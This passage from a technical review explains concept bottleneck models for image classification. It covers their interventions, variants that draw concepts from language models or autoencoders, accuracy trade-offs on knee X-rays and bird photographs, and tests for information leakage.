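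The knee X-rays come from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a study of people who have knee arthritis or are at high risk of it. The data contain 36,369 observations from 4,172 patients, and each observation shows one knee at one visit. The label is a standard grade of severity from 0 to 4. Radiologists also graded 18 concepts in the individual images, so two knees with the same severity can have different concept labels. Koh and colleagues kept ten concepts, which describe bone spurs, narrowing of the joint space and sclerosis (hardened bone) in different parts of the knee. They dropped the other eight, including cysts, because each was absent from at least 95% of the training images and so was too rare for the network to learn.

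These labels also have gaps, because the study graded most concepts only in people who had arthritis in at least one knee at some point. For everyone else, Koh and colleagues followed earlier work in assuming the features were absent. The concepts then could not separate most grade 0 knees from grade 1 knees, so the researchers merged the two grades. A single radiologist graded most of the concepts, while two graded the overall severity.

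None of the ten concepts is a hospital tag. If the engineer from the first section trained a bottleneck on them, the tag could still affect the diagnosis by raising the predicted value for "bone spur", and the explanation would mention a bone spur instead of the tag. Checking concept accuracy might not expose this. Koh and colleagues warn that a model that has learned spurious correlations can still score well if the test images contain the same correlations.

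### Correcting a concept by hand

An intervention replaces one or more predicted concept values and recomputes the label. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a model that separates two species from CUB, the Savannah sparrow and Le Conte's sparrow. The example below uses three of the model's six concepts, with invented numbers.

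The photograph shows a Savannah sparrow with a striped chest, a white throat and no warm-coloured eyebrow. The encoder gets the throat and the eyebrow right but misses the stripes. The label predictor multiplies each value by a weight and adds the results to a constant. A positive total means Savannah and a negative one means Le Conte's.

| Concept | Predicted value | Weight | Contribution | Contribution after intervention |
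|---|---|---|---|---|
| Striped chest | 0.1 | 3 | 0.3 | 3.0 |
| White throat | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Warm-coloured eyebrow | 0.2 | −2 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Constant | | | −1.4 | −1.4 |
| Total | | | −0.6 | 2.1 |

The standard formula 1 / (1 + e^(−total)) turns the total into a probability. At −0.6, the probability of a Savannah sparrow is 0.35, so the model wrongly predicts Le Conte's. A user who knows neither species can still see the stripes and change the first value from 0.1 to 1. The total then rises to 2.1 and the probability to 0.89, so the model correctly predicts a Savannah sparrow.

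An intervention can also show, for example, whether the model would still predict severe arthritis without the bone spur. It does not show how removing the bone spur would affect the patient. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which may help predict arthritis without causing it. Correcting the model's value for swelling can improve the prediction, but reducing the swelling itself would not cure the arthritis.

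Interventions are more complicated on real data. In the sequential and joint models for birds, f receives raw scores rather than probabilities. Certainty would correspond to an infinite score, so Koh and colleagues set a concept that is present to the 95th percentile of the scores in the training data, and one that is absent to the 5th. They change related concepts together, since a person who reports a red wing has in effect ruled out a black one. They also use the visibility records so that an intervention doesn't reveal a feature that isn't visible in the photograph.

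With 28 properties to check, the order matters. Koh and colleagues used a fixed order for knees and a random one for birds. Chauhan and colleagues choose the next question separately for each image, by giving every unchecked concept a score:

score = α · uncertainty + β · influence − γ · cost

Uncertainty is highest when the predicted value is near 0.5. Influence is the expected change in the probability of the current label once the answer is known. Cost accounts for concepts that need a specialist. The weights α, β and γ are tuned on separate data.

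For the sparrow, with equal costs, this rule selects the eyebrow first because its value of 0.2 is closest to 0.5 and its expected influence is the largest. The answer "absent" raises the total only to −0.2, so the label remains wrong. The rule selects the chest next, and that answer corrects the label. The rule is designed to reduce the average number of questions, but it can leave the encoder's high-confidence mistakes until late, and these may matter most for debugging.

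### Reusing a trained network

Few image collections have concept labels like those of CUB, and most later variants try to do without them.

Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, start from a network that somebody has already trained and leave its layers unchanged. The user chooses the concepts and, for each one, collects 50 pairs of images with and without it. These can come from a different dataset. For a classifier of skin lesions, Yuksekgonul and colleagues took eight concepts from a separate collection that dermatologists' criteria describe, such as "blue-whitish veil". Each concept gets a concept activation vector v, as in TCAV, and its value is the position of the image's activations a along that vector:

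value = (a · v) / ‖v‖²

In the earlier TCAV example, where v = (0.8, 0.6), both striped images get the value 8.8 and both random images get 3.8. The last step is to train a sparse linear label predictor (one whose weights are mostly zero) on these values.

The result is a new classifier built on the original network's activations. Its weights explain its own predictions, but the original network may have combined the same activations differently. The new classifier therefore provides only indirect evidence to an engineer evaluating the original.

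When the concepts are too few for the task, Yuksekgonul and colleagues add a second predictor that works directly on the activations, and sum the two outputs. They train it last, so it only makes up for what the concepts miss. This recovers most of the lost accuracy but lets information bypass the bottleneck. For example, a hospital tag could influence the label through the second predictor without changing any concept value.

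Yuksekgonul and colleagues also offer a version that needs no example images. It uses CLIP, an OpenAI model whose image and text encoders produce similar vectors for a picture and a phrase that match. The vector for the word "stripes" can therefore replace one learned from striped images. Candidate words come from ConceptNet, a public database of everyday facts, such as that a cat has whiskers. This version works only if the trained network is CLIP's image encoder, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues consider CLIP unreliable for specialised concepts such as the blue-whitish veil.

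### Concept lists from language models

Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2022), in *Language in a Bottle*, replace the database with GPT-3, an early large language model. Their method, LaBo, collects 500 sentences about each class, splits them into short phrases such as "brown head with white stripes" and deletes the class names. From the candidates S for a class it picks a subset C that maximises

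F(C) = α Σ D(c) + β Σ max sim(s, c)

The first sum runs over the chosen phrases c. D(c) is high if CLIP matches the phrase to images of only a few classes. The second sum runs over all candidates s and adds each one's similarity to the closest chosen phrase, so the selection has to cover different aspects of the class. LaBo adds phrases one by one, each time choosing the one that increases F most.

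The encoder needs no training because each concept value is CLIP's similarity score between the image and the phrase, so only the linear label predictor is trained. The predictor's weight between a phrase and a class starts higher if GPT-3 produced the phrase for that class, which helps when there are few training images.

Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, use CLIP as a teacher instead, so the network underneath can be of any type. They ask GPT-3 for the most important features of a class, the things most often seen around it, and broader categories it belongs to. Five filters then remove phrases that

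1. are longer than 30 characters,
2. are too similar to a class name,
3. are too similar to another concept,
4. match none of the training images well according to CLIP,
5. the network cannot reproduce.

For the fifth filter, the method first trains a linear layer on the network's activations, with one output per concept. For each concept, it compares the layer's outputs q over all training images with CLIP's scores p for the same images. Both lists are rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and training maximises

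sim = (q³ · p³) / (‖q³‖ ‖p³‖),

where q³ means that every entry is cubed. Cubing gives the greatest weight to images with extreme scores: a value of 3 becomes 27, while a value of 1 stays 1. The method drops concepts whose similarity stays below 0.45 on separate images. It then trains a label predictor with 25 to 35 nonzero weights per class. After training, the model no longer needs CLIP, whereas LaBo has to run it on every new image.

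Asking GPT-3 what is seen around a class matters for debugging because the answers can add backgrounds and neighbouring objects to the list. But GPT-3 receives only the class names, so, like the language model in ConEx, it is unlikely to suggest a hospital tag. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong et al., 2026) reports that language models listed "warm to the touch" and "medical report" as concepts for photographs of skin lesions. CLIP returns scores for these phrases too, so a label predictor can use them even though the photographs cannot show them.

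*VLG-CBM* (2024) replaces CLIP's scores with yes-or-no labels. A language model again proposes the concepts, and Grounding DINO, a program that finds objects from a text description, marks where it detects them in the training images. The concept encoder learns from these labels, and a sparse label predictor then learns from the encoder's output. The boxes around the detections help to discard poor ones and can also supply cropped training images, which encourage the encoder to ignore the background.

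To save computation, the original version looks for each concept only in images of the classes that the language model linked it to. De Santis and colleagues object that a concept with positive labels in only one class is almost the same as the class. As with CUB's species-level labels, the encoder can then predict the concept by recognising the class. They therefore test a version that looks for every concept in every image, which they estimate would take about 300 days for ImageNet on a single graphics processor.

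### Concepts from the network's own activations

Methods for discovering concepts in a trained classifier can also supply the concepts for a bottleneck. *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (Schrodi, Schur and colleagues, 2024) applies the matrix factorisation that CRAFT uses, but to all classes together. Nobody chooses or labels the concepts, and as in CRAFT, they have no names.

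Schrodi and colleagues noticed that a prediction can depend on many concepts even when sparse weights limit each class to a few, because different classes use different concepts and the prediction depends on the scores of all classes. In the label-free model for ImageNet, an average of 4,238 of the 4,521 concepts influenced the classification of an image. They add a gate that subtracts a learned threshold from each concept value and sets negative results to zero. With the gate, their own model uses an average of 21 of its 3,000 concepts per image, few enough for a person to check.

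In 2024, Rao and colleagues introduced discover-then-name models, which use the features of a sparse autoencoder trained on CLIP's activations as the bottleneck. Each feature is named after the word whose CLIP vector is closest to the feature's direction. The only other part to train is the label predictor. De Santis and colleagues point out that the method is tied to CLIP and can still produce names for things that are not visible.

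Their own mechanistic concept bottleneck model, published in March 2026, extends this approach to any trained classifier:

1. Train a sparse autoencoder on the classifier's activations and discard features that are rarely active, as long as this hardly affects the classifier's predictions.
2. Show the language model GPT-4.1 ten images that activate a feature strongly, with the relevant regions highlighted, and ten that do not activate it. Ask for a short name that is not a class name, and merge features with nearly identical names.
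3. Give GPT-4.1 about 1,000 images per concept, in grids of 25, and ask which of them show it. Half of the images activate the feature and half do not, and both halves are spread across the classes.
4. Train a new concept layer on these labels, then a sparse linear label predictor on its output.

The autoencoder already supplies a value for every image, but the third step adds new labels because a feature's name is only a guess about what activates it. With these labels, the concept layer learns to predict what GPT-4.1 labels with that name. This loosens the connection to the original classifier. If GPT-4.1 names a feature wrongly, the new layer learns the concept described by the wrong name, and whatever the classifier used may disappear from the model.

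Such errors occurred in some concepts for moles, which referred to skin tone, probably because the highlighting had marked the skin around the mole. The first step could also remove a rare shortcut, because a shortcut that matters for few images has little effect on average performance. Naming and labelling cost about 16 cents per concept, or roughly $420 for the ImageNet model's 2,648 concepts.

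Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *AnyBottle*, try to keep the number of concepts small enough for a person to review. They train an ordinary classifier, the teacher, on the activations of a frozen network, and a sparse autoencoder on the same activations supplies a pool of candidate concepts. The bottleneck, or student, then grows by one concept at a time. In each round, AnyBottle finds the images where the student's concepts explain the teacher's output worst, and within them the patches that matter to the teacher but not to the student. Concepts active in those patches become candidates. Each gets the score

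s = ‖cᵀR‖ / ‖c‖

where c lists the concept's values over all images and R is the part of the teacher's output that the student's concepts leave unexplained. The candidate with the highest score joins the bottleneck. On a set of ten easy classes, the eleventh round added a toothed chain, which helped with chainsaws, and the fifteenth added small spheres, which helped with golf balls.

The final label predictor trains on lists of concepts in the order they were selected, with each list cut off at a random point. It can therefore predict from the first few concepts and stop once its confidence is high enough. It passed 90% confidence after two concepts on a photograph of a gorilla, but took 14 to reach 95% on one of a polar bear.

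In the last step, an AI agent proposes a name for each feature and can test it on edited images, for example to see whether the feature responds to colour or to shape. Stammer and colleagues still want a person to check the names, which is realistic for a few dozen concepts.

AnyBottle selects concepts that reduce the student's disagreement with the teacher, so if the teacher uses a shortcut such as the tag, the student will tend to reproduce it. This would be a defect in a finished product, but it could help the engineer, since the tag might appear on a short list of concepts. The autoencoder must have a feature for the tag, because AnyBottle can't select a concept that is missing from the pool.

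### Captions as a bottleneck

*Caption Bottleneck Models* (Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2026) does not use a list of concepts. Qwen3-VL, a model that accepts images and text, writes five captions for each image from a checklist of attributes such as colour, shape and texture. A program replaces class names and related group terms with a neutral phrase like "the object". A text classifier then learns to predict the label from the captions alone, and the system averages its scores across the five captions.

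After the classifier is trained, the method finds concepts by deleting phrases from the captions of correctly classified training images, measuring how much the correct class's score falls, and grouping similar phrases. Users can intervene by editing the caption. Cagliyan and colleagues test this by inserting the most important phrase for the correct class. That phrase might not describe the photograph, so this test favors the method more than correcting a mistake in the caption would.

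This design reverses the usual arrangement, because anyone can read the captions but the label predictor is a large neural network. Finding out which phrases it used takes a post hoc explanation, so Rudin's objection to such explanations applies here too. Cagliyan and colleagues acknowledge that the method also cannot examine an existing image classifier. But it could keep some shortcuts out of a new one, because a tag that no caption mentions cannot influence the label directly.

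### Who chooses and who labels

| Model | Source of the concepts | Source of the concept values or labels | What is trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Experts or the dataset | People | Concept encoder, label predictor |
| Post-hoc | The user or ConceptNet | People's example images, or CLIP | Concept vectors (if from examples), label predictor |
| LaBo | GPT-3, then a selection rule | CLIP | Label predictor |
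| Label-free | GPT-3, then filters | CLIP | Concept layer, label predictor |
| VLG-CBM | A language model | Grounding DINO | Concept encoder, label predictor |
| Without predefined concepts | Matrix factorisation | The network's activations | Concept vectors, gate, label predictor |
| Discover-then-name | Sparse autoencoder on CLIP | The autoencoder | Autoencoder, label predictor |
| Mechanistic | Sparse autoencoder on the classifier | GPT-4.1 | Autoencoder, concept layer, label predictor |
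| AnyBottle | Sparse autoencoder, then comparison with a teacher | The autoencoder | Autoencoder, teacher, label predictor |
| Caption | Phrases in the captions | Qwen3-VL | Text classifier |

In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) measured how much the labels change when a model replaces people. They gave three models the concept lists of datasets that people had already labelled. Precision is the share of a model's positive labels that agree with the human ones, and recall is the share of human positive labels that the model finds.

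On CUB, Grounding DINO reached a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.90, while CLIP reached 0.53 and 0.58. On photographs of celebrities, with concepts such as hair colour and glasses, Grounding DINO fell to 0.56 and 0.54. LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, did best there, with 0.69 and 0.67. On computer-generated pictures of simple coloured shapes, CLIP had the highest precision, at 0.32. Debole and colleagues suspect that the models did poorly because such pictures differ from their training data, since the colours and shapes are easy to recognise.

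If that is right, good labels on bird photographs are only weak evidence that labels on X-rays or other specialised images will be good. Newer models such as GPT-4.1 may well do better, but De Santis and colleagues could not measure this for the concepts they discovered, because those concepts have no human labels.

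## Measured accuracy with and without a bottleneck

A bottleneck discards everything in the image that its concepts do not describe, so one would expect it to lower accuracy. To measure the effect, Koh and colleagues trained an ordinary network and three kinds of concept bottleneck model on the same images. For birds, they counted wrong answers. For knee severity, graded from 0 to 3 after the two lowest grades were merged, they used the root mean square error (RMSE), a typical distance between the predicted and true grades that gives extra weight to large misses.

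| Model | Knee grade (RMSE) | Knee concepts (RMSE) | Wrong species | Wrong bird concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.529 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.527 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 0.543 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 0.680 | 17.5% | 9.3% |

An ordinary network has no concept outputs, so its concept errors come from linear models that Koh and colleagues fitted to its activations afterwards.

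On the knee task, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy, and the sequential model needed only about a quarter of the training data to match the ordinary network. On the bird task, the joint model was 2.4 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary network, and the other two bottleneck models were more than six points less accurate. Joint training may have preserved accuracy partly through leakage, which is information in the concept values that helps predict the label but isn't part of the concepts' meaning.

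Koh and colleagues also trained a network that predicts concepts and labels side by side. It misclassified 16.2% of the birds, the lowest error rate of the models compared. Learning the concepts therefore helped on birds, and the bottleneck models lost accuracy because they had to predict labels from the concepts alone.

The ranking changed when the background no longer predicted the species in the test images. Koh and colleagues cut the birds out of their photographs and pasted each species onto its own type of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network got 62.7% wrong and the bottleneck models 48% to 50%. Many species share a concept such as black wings, so the concept appears against many backgrounds in training and the encoder is less likely to associate it with one. The protection was only partial, since the concept error was about twice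 as high as on the original photographs.

### When the concepts are enough

Both tasks suit a bottleneck unusually well because the concepts contain most of the information needed to predict the label. Radiologists use the ten knee features to assign the severity grade, and the majority vote described earlier gives every bird species a fixed list of attributes.

Koh and colleagues also analysed a simple case in which the concepts depend linearly on d input values and the label depends linearly on k concepts. With unlimited training data in the limit, they derived

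(excess error of the independent bottleneck) / (excess error of the ordinary model) ≤ ((k/d)σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²).

Excess error is the error above the unavoidable minimum, and σ_C² and σ_Y² measure the noise in the concepts and the label. With 10 concepts, 100 inputs, σ_Y² = 1 and σ_C² = 0.1, the ratio is at most 0.2/1.1, or about 0.18. So a few cleanly labelled concepts can make learning easier, which may explain the result on knees. But the derivation assumes that the label depends on the image only through the concepts.

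In *Concept Embedding Models*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022) tested a case where a bottleneck limits accuracy. They trained models to sort celebrity photographs into 256 classes but gave them only six yes-or-no concepts. Six such answers have 64 possible combinations, so a label predictor that receives only those answers can output at most 64 of the 256 classes.

Even when the concepts are sufficient to determine the label, the label predictor may be too simple to combine them correctly. *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) gives the example of a label that is positive when exactly one of two concepts is present. A linear predictor computes w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + b and predicts a positive label if the total is positive. It needs b < 0 for the case with neither concept, and w₁ + b > 0 and w₂ + b > 0 for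 the cases with one. Adding the last two gives w₁ + w₂ + b > −b > 0, so the predictor wrongly predicts a positive label when both concepts are present. A small neural network could solve the task, but its weights would be harder to interpret.

### Ways to recover accuracy

The simplest way to raise a bottleneck model's accuracy is to add concepts. This makes explanations longer and makes high accuracy weaker evidence that the concepts matter. De Santis and colleagues note that a large enough set of random words can match the accuracy of meaningful concepts.

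Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues instead give each concept more room. In their concept embedding model, the encoder computes two vectors per concept for every image, one for "present" (c⁺) and one for "absent" (c⁻), along with a probability p that the concept is present. The label predictor receives the mixture

ĉ = p c⁺ + (1 − p) c⁻.

If c⁺ = (2, 1), c⁻ = (0, 3) and p = 0.75, the mixture is (1.5, 1.5). When a user confirms the concept, p is set to 1 and the label predictor receives (2, 1). During training, the method replaces each p with the true value a quarter of the time, so the label predictor learns to respond to such corrections.

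When the concepts were incomplete, these models were much more accurate than bottlenecks with one number per concept, by up to 45 percentage points on one artificial task. On the celebrity photographs, they were also about five points more accurate than a network trained without concepts. But the user sees only p in the explanation, while the label depends on whole vectors that vary from image to image. Among birds with white wings, the vectors for "white wings" formed clusters by species, so they encoded much more than wing colour.

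Debot and Marra call these vectors a side channel, a route by which information other than the concept values reaches the label predictor. The extra predictor in post-hoc bottleneck models is another side channel. To measure how much a model depends on its side channel, Debot and Marra replace the channel's content with something that doesn't depend on the image. The sidechannel independence score is the share of images for which the prediction stays the same. A model that keeps its prediction for 600 of 1,000 images scores 60%.

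Models trained only for accuracy scored low, even on a task where the concepts were sufficient and the label predictor was flexible enough to use them. So a model can have good concepts available and still bypass them.

A penalty for changed predictions reduced dependence on the side channel, sometimes with little loss of accuracy. In a model that predicted whether a celebrity was young, accuracy was 84.75% with the penalty and 84.94% without it, and the largest weights moved from unnamed inputs to concepts such as grey hair. When the label predictor was linear but the task was not, as in the example with two concepts, a model could not be both accurate and independent of the side channel.

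Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, avoid side channels by training an unrestricted linear classifier on the same image activations and teaching the bottleneck model to imitate its scores. On 100 ImageNet classes, this raised the bottleneck model's accuracy from 82.27% to 85.47%, compared with 91.30% for the linear classifier. On photographs of places, it closed only about two points of the 14-point gap between the models. The researchers caution that the imitating models still need tests for leakage.

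Changing the underlying models made more difference. With a ResNet and SigLIP, a model that matches images and text, accuracy was 90.12% with the bottleneck and 91.30% without it. With Perception Encoder, a stronger image network, accuracy was 96.14% with the bottleneck and 96.56% without it. A bottleneck model on a strong network can therefore be more accurate than an unrestricted classifier on a weaker one, so the accuracy lost to the bottleneck is clear only when both use the same network.

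For the same reason, the caption bottleneck's 73.9% accuracy on ImageNet is hard to compare with that of models that classify image activations. Cagliyan and colleagues list figures from 65.7% to 83.67% for other concept models on different networks. In their own tests, captions seemed to suit some tasks much better than others. The caption model reached 93.68% on photographs of food but 84.23% on flowers, where several older concept models exceed 94%.

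### Accuracy with a fixed number of concepts

A model that needs hundreds of concepts for one prediction is hard for a person to inspect, so newer studies compare accuracy at the same number of concepts. One measure, the number of effective concepts, is the average number of nonzero weights per class. De Santis and colleagues prefer the number of contributing concepts. They multiply each concept's value by its weight, ignore the sign, and count how many of the largest contributions are needed to reach 95% of the total. If the contributions are 6, 3, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the first three add up to 9.6 out of 10, so the count is three even though five weights are nonzero.

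With an average of five contributing concepts, they measured these accuracies:

| Model | Birds | Skin lesions | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 76.67% | 79.37% | 76.15% |
| Label-free | 58.08% | 61.44% | 62.20% |
| Discover-then-name | 48.12% | 43.92% | 60.23% |
| VLG-CBM, concepts labelled in every image | 69.12% | 64.55% | too costly |
| Mechanistic | 73.70% | 72.75% | 72.18% |

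The discover-then-name model runs on CLIP, so the ordinary network's accuracy isn't its natural upper limit. The mechanistic model, which takes its concepts from the network's own activations, lost three to seven points. Its average loss over six limits from 5 to 30 concepts was two and a half to four points. Concepts the network already uses seem to preserve accuracy better than concepts a language model derives from class names, although the mechanistic model also used labels from GPT-4.1, a stronger labeller than the other models used.

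The hierarchy of bottlenecks in *Concept Flow Models* (2026) also needs fewer concepts. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, it reached 72.29% accuracy with about 55 effective concepts. LaBo reached 70.98% with 184, and an unrestricted linear classifier reached 77.53%. On the human-action dataset UCF101, it matched LaBo with a quarter of the concepts, but both were more than ten points below the unrestricted classifier.

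*Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) measures how well images match concepts in a curved space. With a budget of ten concepts, its model reached 34.6% accuracy on ImageNet, more than double its baseline. The mechanistic model reached 72.18% with five concepts, but the experiments differ, so limiting the number of concepts in both does not make their results comparable. *Flexible Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) sets the limit near 30 concepts.

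AnyBottle limits the concepts used across the whole dataset. Stammer and colleagues report that it matched its teacher on most of six datasets, came within two points on dog breeds and skin lesions, and did slightly better on flowers. On three of the easier datasets, it reached 90% of its final accuracy with 27 or fewer concepts.

### What corrections add

A bottleneck model can also make up for lost accuracy when someone corrects its predicted concepts. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing the predicted values with the dataset's labels. On the knee X-ray task, correcting two concepts lowered the RMSE from more than 0.4 to about 0.3.

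The independent model gained the most from corrections. Without them it was slightly less accurate than the others, but it was more accurate once all ten concepts were correct. It also improved the most on birds, where all models needed corrections to several properties before accuracy rose much. Accuracy before corrections did not reliably predict the gain. A joint bird model that passed probabilities to the label predictor instead of raw scores made more errors at first, 22.4% against 19.9%, but benefited more from corrections. On knees, a linear label predictor gained less than a small neural network with similar initial accuracy, and Koh and colleagues could not explain why.

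The order of corrections also matters. Chauhan and colleagues compared asking questions in random order, in a fixed order that had worked best on separate data, and in an order set for each image by a rule that weighs uncertainty and influence. The fixed order beat random order on birds, chest X-rays and knees, and the adaptive rule beat the fixed order. They report the rule's advantage after five questions as 5–10% in their summary but 20–25% in their results section, so the size of the gain is unclear. An order chosen with knowledge of the true label did noticeably better than the rule, which leaves room for improvement. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) found that the performance of such rules varies with the number of corrections, the effort they take, the training scheme and the data, so no single order is best in all settings.

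In one of Chauhan and colleagues' examples, the adaptive rule selects questions about a bird's wing shape, because its wings are closed, and about the colour under its tail, because that part is in shadow. The answers would be informative, but a user with only the photograph could not give them. The simulation takes them from the species' labels instead. Correcting every concept for a bird therefore practically gives the model the species, and the end of the curve mainly measures whether the label predictor can identify a species from its list of attributes.

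Cagliyan and colleagues' test of the caption bottleneck reveals the correct class more directly, by inserting the true class's most important phrase. For the 20 classes with the most errors in each dataset, this raised accuracy from 41.7% to 55.5% on birds, from 60.6% to 72.8% on flowers and from 62.3% to 75.2% on CIFAR-100.

This shows that editing the text changes the prediction in the expected direction, although the model still misclassified 44.5% of the bird images even with the added phrase. The test can't show how much a user would gain, because a user would have to know the class to choose the phrase, and then wouldn't need the classifier. It also doesn't show that a missing or wrong description caused the original error. A more informative test would have people correct the caption after seeing only the photograph, and add phrases from wrong classes to measure how easily a false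 description causes a wrong prediction.

### Separating bad concepts from bad designs

With real photographs, it is hard to tell whether a model fails because of its design or its concepts. For *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) therefore generated images from known rules. In one task, the model sorts cartoon robots into two types according to their body parts. The training images contain only six of the ten foot shapes. The "oracle" concept set includes whether the feet are pointed or flat, which is the general property that the rule uses. The "discovered" set replaces this property with the six specific shapes that an annotator would have seen.

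The comparison included the standard and embedding models, ProbCBM, which represents each concept by a range of uncertain values, and ECBM, which learns concepts and labels together. An ordinary network reached 88% accuracy.

| Model | Oracle set, uncorrected | Oracle set, all corrected | Discovered set, uncorrected | Discovered set, all corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard bottleneck | 84.5% | 92.0% | 77.6% | 85.7% |
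| Concept embedding | 84.2% | 89.2% | 85.8% | 87.6% |
| ProbCBM | 86.8% | 90.2% | 86.1% | 86.1% |
| ECBM | 87.3% | 91.0% | 74.0% | 84.3% |

For the standard model, the shortfall with discovered concepts comes from the data. In the test, 40% of the robots have feet of an unseen shape. All six foot concepts are correctly labelled "absent" for these robots, so correcting the concepts can't show whether the feet are pointed. With every concept corrected, the model was right on 77% of these robots and 92% of the others. With the oracle set, it was right on 91% of these robots and 93% of the others.

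The other designs could in principle get the missing information from the image, but each failed for a different reason. The embedding model's vectors contained the foot shape, but in a form that the label predictor had not learned to use. A classifier trained on the vectors of robots with unseen feet recovered the shape with 99% accuracy, while one trained on familiar feet reached only 30% to 90% on the unseen ones. For concepts it could not detect, ProbCBM had learned nearly identical vectors for "present" and "absent", so a correction removed image information and added almost nothing. ECBM became eight percentage points more accurate when Skirzyński and colleagues stopped training it on the incomplete concepts.

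When CLIP automatically labelled the discovered concepts, correcting all of them lowered the label-free model's accuracy from 71.9% to 53.6%, little better than guessing. Skirzyński and colleagues attribute the drop to leakage, since correcting a concept also erases hidden information the model relied on.

Which concepts a corrector got wrong also mattered. A simulated expert and a language model each answered about 80% of the questions correctly, but on the oracle and discovered sets the standard model recovered 42% of the possible gain with the expert and only 11% with the language model. The language model's answers were no better than guesses on whether a robot had knees, the concept that most often needed correction.

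In the second task, a model checks whether a completed Sudoku board is valid and refers uncertain boards to a person. Each of the 27 concepts represents whether one row, column or block contains every digit once. At a required accuracy of 99%, the standard bottleneck could decide 79.8% of the boards without help, while an ordinary network could decide 2.6%. The bottleneck does much better here because it divides a hard problem into simple checks.

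However, a valid board passes only if all 27 checks are right. If each check fails independently 1% of the time, the model rejects 1 − 0.99²⁷ = 24% of valid boards, and at 3% it rejects 56%. When Skirzyński and colleagues blurred the handwriting by reducing the resolution, accuracy on each concept fell by only a few points, but the share of boards that the standard model could decide alone fell to 58.8%.

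## Tests for hidden information in concept bottlenecks

Skirzyński and colleagues' label-free robot model became less accurate when they corrected every concept. They attributed the drop to leakage, which is label information hidden in the concept values. Leakage tends to raise accuracy, so high accuracy does not rule it out. When leakage occurs, the named concepts no longer account for the prediction.

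### Two species with the same answers

Two invented bird species, A and B, both have a striped chest and no white throat, so these two concepts cannot distinguish them. Suppose the concept encoder still gives each species slightly different values. The label predictor computes chest − throat − 0.6 and chooses A if the result is positive and B if it is negative.

| Bird | Striped chest | White throat | Total | Predicted species |
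|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | A |
| Species B | 0.7 | 0.3 | −0.2 | B |
| Either species, after a user confirms both concepts | 1 | 0 | 0.4 | A |

All the predicted values are correct when rounded to yes or no, so concept accuracy is 100%. Species accuracy is also 100%, although the true concepts provide no information about the species. The explanation for both birds is "striped chest, no white throat", which cannot account for their different labels. If a user intervenes by confirming the true concepts of a species B bird, the model's correct prediction becomes wrong.

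Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, gives formal definitions. They use mutual information, I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A reduces the uncertainty about B. With Cᵢ for the true value of concept i, Ĉᵢ for its predicted value and Y for the label, there is

- task leakage if I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y), and
- inter-concept leakage if I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ) for some other concept j.

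If the two species are equally common, the true value of "striped chest" provides 0 bits of information about the species and the predicted value provides 1 bit, which is enough to identify the species.

Joint training can reach a lower total loss by using this kind of code. The usual concept loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the encoder gives to the true answer. For a species B bird, moving the values from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.7, 0.3) raises the summed concept loss by 0.50, but the label loss can fall from 0.69, the loss of a coin toss, almost to zero if the label predictor uses large weights. At λ = 0.01, the weighted concept loss rises by only 0.005, and even at λ = 1 the rise is smaller than the drop in label loss.

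Independent and sequential training remove this incentive because they train the encoder without the label loss. The encoder may still happen to be less certain about the chests of one species, and a sequentially trained label predictor can exploit that. Large concept sets worsen the problem because each concept adds another number that can carry information about the class.

### Bottlenecks with a single concept

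Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, tested for leakage by shrinking the bottleneck to one concept. They trained a model on the knee X-rays for each of the ten concepts and compared it with an "oracle" that predicted the severity grade from that concept's true value. A model without leakage should not clearly beat the oracle.

Averaged over the ten concepts, the typical error (RMSE) was 0.69 for the oracle, 0.68 for independent models and 0.64 for sequential models, but only 0.47 for joint models, even with λ = 1. Using one concept alone, the oracle's error was 0.80 and the joint model's was 0.44. Adding the other nine concepts hardly improved the joint model's error, which fell to 0.42. The joint model had apparently turned a single number, labelled as one feature of the knee, into an estimate of overall severity.

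Debole and colleagues extend the idea to a score for a whole bottleneck. They rank the concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the label, weakest first. They then train pairs of simple classifiers to predict the label from the first concept, the first two, and so on. One classifier in each pair receives the true values and the other the predicted ones. The leakage score is the average advantage of the classifiers that receive predicted values, with negative advantages counted as zero and the result rescaled to a maximum of 1. They give the example of a celebrity classifier that encodes the name of a basketball team in its value for "young", which helps it predict "male". The score requires true concept labels, which most users of label-free models do not have.

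### Evidence from the wrong part of the image

Margeloiu and colleagues also looked at where in an image the evidence for a concept came from. They made heatmaps for concepts instead of labels, using Integrated Gradients, a saliency method that adds up gradients between a noise image and the real photograph. On bird photographs whose concepts the models predicted correctly, the heatmap for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and the one for "leg color" missed the legs. This happened with both joint and independent training. They caution that saliency methods may not suit concept bottlenecks, so the heatmaps alone are weak evidence.

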